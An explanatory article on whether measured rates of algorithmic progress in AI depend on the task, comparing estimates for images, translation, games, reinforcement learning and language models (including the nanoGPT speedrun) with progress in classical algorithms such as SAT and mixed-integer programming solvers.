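# Does the Measured Rate of Algorithmic Progress in AI Depend on the Task?

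## What does it mean to say that algorithms improve by some factor a year?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. It comes from better training methods and, in most studies, better data. Researchers usually state it as a yearly factor. If a level of performance that took 100 units of computing last year takes 33 this year, algorithms have improved by about 3×.

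Reports and forecasts mostly quote that same figure, 3× a year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment with expert advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, give it for language models and add that rates from 2× to 6× remain possible. Both the figure and the range come from one work, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). The width of the range matters because the factors compound. Over four years, 2× a year makes 16×, 3× makes 81×, and 6× makes about 1,300×. (Bengio and colleagues write that the upper bound could mean 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030, which fits 2× or 3× a year much better than 6×.)

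To get their 3× figure, Ho and colleagues held fixed how well a model predicts the text of two collections, one of Wikipedia articles and the other called the Penn Treebank. They used models published between 2012 and 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. So the figure does not directly measure progress in writing software or answering exam questions, and it leaves out everything developers do to a model after pre-training. Studies that held other things fixed got different numbers. When the research group Epoch AI collected the published estimates in 2026, the error bars on those estimates ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

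### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute used in such runs grows about 5× a year.

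The result of training needs a measure too, and the oldest one for language models is loss. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Text can't be predicted perfectly, so the loss never reaches zero, and researchers call the lowest possible loss the irreducible loss.

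A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. A point gained at one score can represent more progress than a point gained at another. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, remark that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both gains are five points, but the first cuts errors about 500-fold and the second cuts them by less than half. This is a large part of why researchers measure progress in compute, which has the same unit on every test.

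A scaling law connects the two sides. It is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss or capability to training compute. A common form is

$$L = E + A \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, C the training compute, and A and α are constants. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted it to small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and got E = 1.9, A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the formula gives a loss of 4.7, and at 10¹⁷ FLOP 4.2. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of whatever loss remains above the floor, so the reducible part makes a straight line on logarithmic axes. Bengio and colleagues caution that such laws are regularities in past data and may break down beyond the range in which anyone has checked them.

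### The compute-equivalent gain

In an invented example, an old training method scores 20 points on a test with 10²⁰ FLOP and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A newer method scores 26 with the same 10²⁰ FLOP. The old method would need about 4 times as much compute (10^0.6) to score 26. That factor of 4 is the compute-equivalent gain of the new method, and the old method is the reference algorithm.

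The term comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, who wanted a common way to compare techniques that improve different benchmarks. As in the calculation just used, they measure the score with and without the technique at the same compute, estimate the compute C′ that would reach the better score without it, and divide C′ by the compute actually used. They warn that a technique with a gain of 5 on one benchmark is not necessarily as useful overall as five times the compute, because more training compute tends to help on many tasks, while teaching a model to use a calculator helps on few.

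To become a rate, a gain needs a period. If the two methods in the example are one year apart, algorithms improved by 4× a year; if they are two years apart, by 2× a year. Many studies quote a halving time instead, the time in which the compute for the fixed result falls by half. For a yearly factor g it is, in months,

$$T = 12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}$$

so 3× a year is a halving time of about 7.6 months, 16× is about 3 months and 60× about 2 months. The last two rates are estimates from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Halving times make big disagreements look small. Between 16× and 60× a year there is only one month, yet after two years the gap between the two is a factor of 14. Run backwards, the formula also shows where the official range came from: Ho and colleagues estimated a halving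 time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is 2.7× a year with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×.

Similar rates may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares three well-known figures, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8-month figure is an estimate by Ho and colleagues, and the 6-month figure comes from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that algorithms improve 4× a year. Both are about training, while the 7½-month figure is based on the falling price of running existing models, after correcting for cheaper hardware. The similarity of the three figures is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

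### When one number is enough

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. With a gain of 4, a run of 10²¹ FLOP with the new method matches a run of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP with the old one. If physical compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. In a 2020 summary of Hernandez and Brown's work, OpenAI compared the idea to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could do more in 2019 than in 2012. The comparison is also apt because an inflation rate depends on the basket of goods used to measure it, just as a measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on the task.

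The multiplication is valid only if the old and new methods give parallel lines when capability is plotted against the logarithm of compute. The new method then reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every level of capability, so one number fully describes the improvement. If the slopes differ, the gain changes with the amount of compute.

Suppose the new method in the example still scores 26 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but its score rises by 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, while the old method's rises by 10. The gains are then as follows.

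| Compute used by the new method | Gain if the lines are parallel | Gain if the new line is steeper |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 4× | 1.3× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 4× | 4× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 4× | 13× |
| 10²² FLOP | 4× | 40× |

In general, if the old line has slope b and the new one has slope b′, the gain is proportional to C raised to the power (b′/b − 1). The gain is the same at every level of compute only when the slopes are equal. Here the exponent is one half, so a hundred times more compute makes the gain ten times larger. Below about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new method is worse than the old one.

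When the slopes differ, even "the gain at 10²¹ FLOP" is ambiguous, because it depends on which method gets 10²¹ FLOP. The old method needs 13 times more compute to match the new one at 10²¹ FLOP, which is the comparison in the recipe by Davidson and colleagues, but the new method needs only about 5 times less to match the old one at 10²¹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues, who found different slopes in real models, therefore treat the gain as a function of compute and use the word "multiplier" only for its value at one stated point. They add that the gain may not exist if the old method levels off below the score in question. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a related distinction between compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale.

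The same condition applies to the cost of using a model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared ways of scoring AI agents against the money spent on running them. The spending needed to reach a fixed score summarises an agent's ability if each new generation cuts the spending needed for every score by the same factor. METR sees some reason to doubt this, since newer models reach certain scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached however much was spent.

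Published totals of effective compute often rest on an untested assumption of parallel lines. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 25-fold algorithmic gain by a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. But the 25-fold gain was measured on image classifiers trained with less than 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the 300,000-fold growth comes from far larger runs, some of which trained programs to play Go and video games. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper speculative and thought 25 was more likely to be too low than too high. Ho and colleagues similarly multiplied a 22,000-fold gain by a million-fold growth in compute, but noted that no direct comparison in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

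### What a study has to choose

Calculating a yearly factor requires choosing a reference task, a threshold (the score every compared model must reach), a training scale, a reference algorithm, a period, and a definition of compute. Three of the works above made very different choices.

| Choice | Hernandez and Brown | Ho and colleagues | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference task | Classifying images (ImageNet) | Predicting text (WikiText, Penn Treebank) | An average of ten benchmarks |
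| Threshold | 79.1% accuracy, with five guesses per image | None singled out; one rate for every level of loss | Separate levels in steps of five points |
| Scale | At or below the compute of AlexNet, a 2012 model | Over eight orders of magnitude, with one rate for all | Whatever the cheapest model at each level used |
| Reference algorithm | AlexNet | The typical method of an earlier year | The earliest model in the data at each level |
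| Period | 2012–2019 | 2012–2023 | 2023–2025 |
| Compute counted | Final training run | Pre-training | Epoch AI's estimates of training compute |

The last row can determine whether there is any gain at all. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for 3% of its training compute. If only DistilBERT's training is counted, compute fell about 33-fold for nearly the same result. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and counting both brings the total to 103% of the original compute, so there is no saving.

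Compute used after training raises a similar problem. In one technique from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picks the best. On their benchmark, this improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer took about 200 times more compute to produce. A study that measures only training compute would count the improvement but omit the extra compute needed for each answer.

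Most studies also leave out the compute used to find the method. Before a final training run, companies run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). If a new method takes a lot of this work to find, its final run can use little compute even though the whole project used much more.

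All three works in the table start from results that some model had already achieved. Catch-up progress is the rate of decline in the compute needed to repeat such a result, and anyone with release dates, scores and compute estimates can measure it. Frontier progress is how much new methods raise the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out that measuring frontier progress requires knowing how far the methods of 2012 would have got with vastly more compute, and nobody carried out that training run.

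## How much do measured rates differ between AI tasks?

Researchers have measured catch-up progress in image classification, translation, text prediction and several kinds of game. Published halving times range from 25 days to two years. Some of that range may come from differences in what the studies count, when they start and how they estimate a trend from a few models, rather than from the task itself. Most of the estimates date from before 2025, and only a series of public speed records runs into 2026.

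### Images, translation and games

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They retrained the models from public code, mostly with the settings that came with it. They calculated each model's training compute by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images in one pass through the data, and the number of passes needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. ShuffleNet v2, from 2018, needed 25 times less, and EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less. Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet-b0, the compute needed halved every 16 months on average, which is a 1.7× efficiency gain per year. Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, would have given an 11× gain over the same period. Most of EfficientNet-b0's saving came from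 needing 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, and each pass also took half as many operations.

The 44× figure also depends on choices that have little to do with images. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its data, but after 62 its accuracy was already 78.8%, close to the final 79.1%. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30× if its developers had stopped there. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model, mattered even more. Many of the newer models reached AlexNet's level at exactly the 31st pass, because the standard schedule cut the learning rate tenfold at that point. When Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a smooth decline, measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy.

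They also tried a higher level, the 92.9% accuracy of ResNet-50, a model from 2015. EfficientNet-b1 matched it four years later with 10 times less compute, a halving time of 17 months, and they were surprised at how close this came to the first result. (The table that OpenAI published lists the compute of the two models as 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, which is a factor of 23. If those entries are right and the 10× is wrong, the halving time is about 12 months.)

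The translation estimates use published compute figures. In 2017 the transformer matched Seq2Seq, a system from 2014, on a standard English-to-French test with 61 times less compute. It also matched GNMT, a stronger system from 2016, with 9 times less. By these two comparisons, the compute needed halved every six months and every four months, respectively, much faster than for images.

Measured rates for games are even faster, but the evidence for them is much weaker. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from a year earlier, with 8 times less compute. OpenAI retrained OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, and surpassed the original with 5 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown put the two versions two months apart, which gives the 25-day halving time, but OpenAI's summary of the same work gives three months. A fivefold gain over two months is about 16,000× a year, while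 the same gain over three months is 625× a year. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota results each come mostly from one research group over a short time, and should not count as the same kind of rate as the others.

### Fitting a trend to published models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, also used ImageNet and estimated a halving time of about nine months. They fitted a formula to the accuracy, compute and training set size of about a hundred published models from AlexNet onward, without retraining any of them. In the formula, accuracy rises with compute, the number of training images and the calendar year.

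The halving time comes from comparing two coefficients in that formula. Each year adds 0.159 to the formula's measure of effective compute, and each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of physical compute adds 0.154. A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data, the mean halving time was 8.95 months, equivalent to a 2.5× gain per year, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months.

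Ho and colleagues carried this approach over to text prediction. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and let both terms shrink with a model's publication date Y:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here a and b are the yearly rates of improvement, and Y₀ is a reference year. The fit gives T_N, the time better methods take to help as much as doubling N, and T_D, the equivalent time for D. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the rates 1/T_N and 1/T_D add, so the halving time for compute is 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D).

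Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models, of which 231 had all the information the formula needs. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, which is the basis for the usual figure of 3× a year. The ten best versions together give a median of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The total gain of 22,000× is an extrapolation from 2014 to 2023 and implies a halving time of 7.5 months. At 8.4 months, the total would be about 7,000×. Epoch AI reports a wider interval from updated data, 1.5× to 64× a year, and notes objections to the assumption that all laboratories improve at the same pace.

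### Learning from less experience

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error in a game or simulation. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used published training curves to find how many frames of the game or simulation each method needed to reach a fixed score. This is different from measuring compute, because a program can learn from fewer frames if it has a larger network or goes over each frame more often, both of which take more compute.

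On 57 Atari games, the experience needed to match an older program's score halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on the older program. On simulated robots, the halving time was 5 to 24 months for programs given the exact state of the simulation and 4 to 9 months for programs that had to work from images. Even so, the most experience used in any Atari project rose from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion by the end of the data.

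Some of the measured progress also came from a shift in researchers' interests. In 2019, two new results greatly reduced the experience needed to reach low Atari scores, but both essentially used Rainbow, a 2017 method, with different settings. Dorner reads them as a sign of renewed interest in learning from very little experience rather than new ideas about how to do it.

### Speed records for GPT-2-level models

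OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019 in several sizes, the smallest with 124 million parameters. In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and his collaborators trained a model of that size to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) turned this into an open contest, usually called the nanoGPT speedrun. Entrants must reach the same loss on the same chips and may not alter the stream of training text, but they may change almost everything else.

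They got the time below three minutes by mid-January 2025. In May 2026, three students set a record of 81.2 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), an account by one of them. The time fell from 45 minutes to 81.2 seconds in two years, a factor of 33, or 5.8× a year. On average, it halved every 4.7 months.

These figures are times rather than operation counts, but the difference is small here. Hans Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimated the training compute of the record runs and found that nearly all the time saved came from using fewer operations. Everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed about 1.1×.

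The pace was very uneven. The record time fell 15-fold in the first seven and a half months, or about 70× a year, and 2.2-fold in the next 16 months, or 1.8× a year. Within this slower period, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes.

The rapid early gains came mostly from catching up with published research. METR (2026) classified 77 records up to March 2026 by the source of their main idea. Together, these records gave a 31× speedup. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software libraries contributed 6.7×, adaptations of existing work 3.0×, and ideas that originated in the contest 1.6×. Counting only the last group gives a rate of about 1.3× a year, but this excludes anything researchers invented elsewhere in the same two years.

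So it is far from clear that the gain came between 2024 and 2026. Gundlach measures the gain from 2019, when GPT-2 came out. A gain of roughly 30× over seven years is 1.6× a year, and METR cites a separate analysis by the economist Parker Whitfill that found a similar result. The contest forbids changes to the training text, so this rate leaves out gains from better data. Gundlach estimates that better data, and better choices about how much of it to use and how often to repeat it, would add another factor of about 10 and bring the rate to 2.2× a year. He considers that factor much less certain, because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2.

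Karpathy's later project nanochat has a different target, which is to match the largest GPT-2's average score on 22 evaluations. According to his January 2026 calculation, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI's 2019 run took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000, while nanochat beat the score in 3.04 hours for about $73. The cost fell by about 600× in seven years, or 2.5× a year, but part of that is due to cheaper hardware. Gundlach estimates that the price of a unit of peak computing power fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. Removing that factor leaves about 54×, or 1.8× a year, for better methods, better data and fuller use of the chips combined.

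### The estimates side by side

Only the last three rows of the table contain anything newer than 2023. The yearly factors follow from the halving times or from the total gains and dates. "Experience" means frames of a game or simulation.

| Task and level to match | Source | Period | What the study counts | Halving time | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, AlexNet | Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Compute | 16 months | 1.7× |
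| Images, ResNet-50 | Hernandez and Brown | 2015–2019 | Compute | 17 months | 1.6× |
| Images, no single level | Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Compute | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Translation, Seq2Seq | Hernandez and Brown | 2014–2017 | Compute | 6 months | 3.9× |
| Translation, GNMT | Hernandez and Brown | 2016–2017 | Compute | 4 months | 9× |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | Hernandez and Brown | 1 year | Compute | 4 months | 8× |
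| Dota 2, OpenAI Five | Hernandez and Brown | 2 months | Compute | 25 days | about 16,000× |
| Text prediction, no single level | Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Compute | 8.4 months | 2.7× |
| Atari games, four levels | Dorner | 2015–2020 | Experience | 10–18 months | 1.6–2.3× |
| Simulated robots, from exact state | Dorner | to 2020 | Experience | 5–24 months | 1.4–5.3× |
| Simulated robots, from images | Dorner | to 2020 | Experience | 4–9 months | 2.5–8× |
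| Text prediction, loss of 3.28 | djdumpling | 2024–2026 | Time on fixed chips | 4.7 months | 5.8× |
| The same, dated from GPT-2 | Gundlach | 2019–2026 | Compute | 17 months | 1.6× |
| 22 evaluations, largest GPT-2 | Willison | 2019–2026 | Dollars | 9 months | 2.5× |

### Different rates on the same task

The image rows disagree, so the task alone doesn't determine the measured rate. Two of them imply halving times of 16 or 17 months, and the third implies 9. One of two reasons Erdil and Besiroglu suggest is that Hernandez and Brown chose an easy accuracy level, which makes progress look slow. But Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate is 7.7 months at a fixed accuracy of 60%, slightly below AlexNet's 63% on the stricter one-guess measure, so an easy level can't explain a halving time of 16 months.

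Their other reason is that retrained old models benefit from modern software libraries, so the comparison misses whatever those libraries contributed. This matters little when compute is measured in operations, because a faster library performs the same operations in less time. It could matter for models whose compute they inferred from training time. For many of those, they assumed the chips ran at 30% of peak speed. If newer software let chips run faster than that, they undercounted the newer models' operations and overestimated progress.

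The choice of models probably matters more. Hernandez and Brown drew their trend through the models that reached one performance level with the least compute. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted theirs to published models of every level, but left out any designed by automated search, such as EfficientNet, the end point of the 44× trend. Chance may also account for much of the gap, since Epoch AI points out that the interval around the nine-month estimate includes 16 months.

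The unit of measurement can make a much larger difference. In DawnBench, a public contest, entrants cut the cost of training to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 within about a year, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found a factor of 10 over four years for the same images and accuracy. Dollar costs also fall when cloud computing gets cheaper and when programmers use chips more fully. Dorner notes that another early entry cost $1,113, and starting from that entry would reduce the factor to 88.

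The table gives rates of 1.6×, 2.7× and 5.8× a year for text prediction. The 1.6× and 5.8× rates come from nearly the same set of records and differ almost entirely because of their starting dates. The rates for text prediction alone span most of the range between tasks, excluding the short Go and Dota comparisons and the one-year translation result.

The measured rate also depends on the period studied, because a single invention can bring a large gain. Ho and colleagues estimate that switching from earlier architectures to the transformer improved text prediction as much as using 7.2 times more compute would have (with an interval from 3.3 to 46). That equals nearly two years of average progress. The periods in both translation rows end with the transformer. A study that covers only one to three years and ends with such a large invention will find a fast rate on almost any task that the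 invention helps.

### Different tasks with the same method

A fairer test keeps the method fixed and changes the task. Erdil and Besiroglu's study of images and Ho and colleagues' study of text come close to this, since both fit a scaling law with a time trend to published models. Their halving times are 8.95 months for images and 8.4 months for text. That gap is much smaller than the one between the 9 and 16 months that two different methods give for images alone. The intervals are too wide to show that the rates for images and text are equal, but the table gives no good reason to think they differ.

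Reinforcement learning provides better evidence of a real difference. Dorner applied the same procedure to both tasks, and the range for robots controlled from images (4 to 9 months) does not overlap with the range for Atari (10 to 18 months). Some of this gap is probably due to the age of the tests. Work on robots controlled from images started from a weak 2018 method, and rapid gains are easy from a weak start, as also happened in the first months of the nanoGPT speedrun. The difference is also in the amount of training experience needed, and may not carry over to compute.

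Speed contests could provide cleaner comparisons, because every entry in a contest must reach the same target on the same hardware. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* reports one for models that make predictions from tables of data. Its entrants cut the training time from 74.32 to 0.92 minutes, an 81-fold speedup, compared with 33-fold for the nanoGPT speedrun. But each speedup depends on how well the organisers had tuned the starting code, so the larger one does not necessarily mean that the task allows faster progress.

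Among the estimates that count compute, the difference between images and translation is the most likely to come from the task. Hernandez and Brown measured both by holding performance fixed, and the dates that OpenAI published allow a comparison over almost the same years. From GoogLeNet in September 2014 to the first ShuffleNet in July 2017, the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 4.9-fold, or about 1.8× a year. The compute needed to match Seq2Seq's translation quality fell by 3.9× a year between 2014 and 2017. The period therefore can't explain why the yearly factor for translation was about twice as large. Part of the explanation may be that the Seq2Seq entry was an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks and so takes more compute to train than a single one. The rest is mostly the transformer, which researchers developed for translation and which none of the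 image classifiers in the comparison used. The task mattered in that sense, but a comparison that includes one such large invention can't show whether translation would have kept improving faster.

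## Did sorting, search and optimisation algorithms show the same spread?

Classical computing offers cleaner tests of algorithmic progress, because a problem such as sorting a list has an exact definition and every correct method gives the same answer. Bubble sort takes about n² steps to sort n items, while merge sort takes about n log n. With base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, merge sort is about 100 times faster on a list of 1,000 items and 50,000 times faster on a list of 1,000,000. Even here, the size of the improvement depends on the length of the list. If the two methods had appeared ten years apart, the rate of progress would have been 1.6× a year for the short list and 3× a year for the long one.

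### Progress on 113 textbook problems

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, made the first broad survey of algorithmic gains. They took 113 problems that textbook authors considered important from 57 textbooks, and traced the algorithms for each problem through more than 1,100 research papers. They call the algorithms for one problem a family. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case number of steps by more than a constant factor. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

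Nearly half of the algorithm families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, or over 11×. In a typical case of such rapid improvement, the first known algorithm took exponential time, so each added item multiplied the work, and a later one took time that grew only as a fixed power of the number of items. This spread is wider than the one between AI tasks, where most estimates lie between 1.4× and 9× a year.

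The comparison with hardware depends on problem size. Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress with a standard processor benchmark, using data from 1978 to 2017.

| Problem size (n) | Improvement of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% a year | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% a year | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% a year | 43% |

The median algorithm family improved more than hardware only at problem sizes above about a trillion. Gains can also vary widely with problem size within a single family. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the total gain is 15× at a size of 100 and about 4 million× at a size of 100 million.

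As with AI translation, the measured rate also depends on the period, because improvements come in rare jumps. For example, one family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, the first method, from 1977, took n³ steps, and by 1982 the best one took n. For a million numbers, that is a 10¹²-fold improvement, or about 250× a year over those five years. Nobody has lowered the exponent since, because any method has to read the whole list, so the average from 1977 to 2021 is only 1.9× a year.

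Theoretical step counts don't always predict how fast programs run. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed fuller step counts, with constants, for 65% of the families and found that the constants hardly changed the results. The exceptions include matrix multiplication, where the theoretically fastest methods have such large constants that nobody uses them. In linear programming, which seeks the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, the ellipsoid method is guaranteed to run in polynomial time. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) notes that no implementation of it has worked well in practice, while versions of the older simplex method, which lack the guarantee, have worked extremely well.

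Progress is also uneven on other measures. In nearly 80% of families, no later algorithm reduced the growth of memory use with problem size, according to *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025). In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) asked how much faster 118 problems can be solved if the answer may be slightly wrong. They found no noticeable speed-up for 85–90% of the problems, while a few gained more than 1,000% a year. One of the largest gains was for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, but a method that guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the optimal length can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. Li and colleagues also cite a reason why so many families show no improvement, which is that the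 best exact algorithm for about half of the problems already has the lowest possible growth rate.

### Measured performance in six domains

An earlier survey, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), relied mostly on competition results and timed runs. It covered satisfiability (SAT), games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or proving that none exist. Grace's main example from operations research was mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming where some of the quantities must be whole numbers.

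| Domain | Measured progress | Part due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, 2007–2011 | 12–29% less time each year | Nearly all; hardware changed little |
| Chess | About 50 Elo rating points a year | About half |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year | About half |
| Factoring | Record grew by about 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulation | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
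| Mixed-integer programming | Speed doubled every year | All; hardware fixed |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

(Her summary puts the SAT figure at 5–15% a year, which is lower than most of the figures in her own tables.)

Grace concludes that gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, but this is a rough judgement because the domains have no common unit. Each doubling of a chess program's speed doubles the number of positions it examines but adds a roughly constant amount to its Elo rating, so whether progress seems to accelerate depends on the unit. In factoring, the computing time used for each record also grew about 10,000-fold after 1990, which makes it hard to isolate the contribution of better methods.

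She also warns that people tend to notice problems after the algorithms for them have improved. The physics figures come from a report that argued for more funding of simulations, and mixed-integer programming drew attention because of its speed-ups. The SAT competitions were less open to this selection, and their rate of improvement was much slower, at 1.1× to 1.4× a year compared with 2× for mixed-integer programming.

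### Old programs on new computers

Rerunning old software separates the effects of algorithms and hardware more directly. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three SAT solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number of problems that at least one solver in the group finished.

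| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

By this count, two decades of better algorithms and two decades of better hardware each added 37 solved problems. Comparing individual solvers slightly favours the algorithms, since the new solvers finished 77 to 106 problems on the old computer and the old solvers finished 71 to 93 on the new one. But the measured contribution of algorithms depends on the computer used, as the newer solvers added 37 problems on the 1999 computer and 74 on the 2019 one.

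Individual programs differed even more. One old solver, siege, solved 37 problems on the old computer and 93 on the new one, while another, Grasp, went only from 73 to 76. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, was the best of the three new solvers on the new computer but the worst on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison for linear and mixed-integer programming. For each problem, it compared the fastest of several old solvers with the fastest of several new ones, all run on the same modern computer. The new solvers were about 9 times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones, while hardware improved about 20-fold over the same two decades. These gains work out to 1.12× a year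 for linear programming, 1.22× for mixed-integer programming and 1.16× for hardware. Both algorithmic rates are below the estimates for image classification and text prediction, which start at about 1.6× a year.

### Which problems go into the average

The 50-fold figure covers only the 105 of 339 mixed-integer problems that both old and new solvers could solve within a day. In the most recent of the three collections Koch and colleagues used, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems even with a full day on a modern computer. The new solvers typically needed less than two minutes for these.

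To include those failures in a single average, researchers usually count an unfinished run as taking exactly the time limit, or a multiple of the limit as a penalty. Koch and colleagues calculated how the "speed-up" on that collection changes with the convention.

| Time entered for an unfinished run | Limit of 1 hour | Limit of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The limit itself | 37× | 335× |
| 10 times the limit | 226× | 1,647× |
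| 100 times the limit | 1,374× | 8,125× |

These figures come from the same programs and the same problems, yet over 20 years they correspond to rates from 1.2× to 1.6× a year. Hernandez and Brown argue that a time limit makes old solvers look faster than they are, so the estimate of progress is conservative. This is true for each unfinished problem if the limit is recorded as the solving time, because the old solver would have needed longer. But nobody knows how much longer, so any penalty for not finishing is a guess. Koch and colleagues therefore report two results: the 50-fold speed-up on problems that both generations solve, and the 62% of problems that only the new solvers can solve. Reporting them separately seems better, since an average of the two has no clear meaning.

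Unfinished runs probably also explain a large disagreement about CPLEX, a commercial solver. Grace's estimate of a doubling every year draws on tests of successive CPLEX versions from 1991 to 2007, and 16 doublings would make about 65,000×. A study by Lodi, which Koch and colleagues summarise, compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly and found 68×, or 1.3× a year. The 1991 version could finish only 15% of the test problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds, so for most problems the limit was used as its running time. Comparing each version with the one just before it leaves fewer unfinished runs at each step, and the steps multiply to a much larger total. The larger totals are still cited, for example in *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), which gives a gain of 780,000× from 1991 to 2015, excluding hardware.

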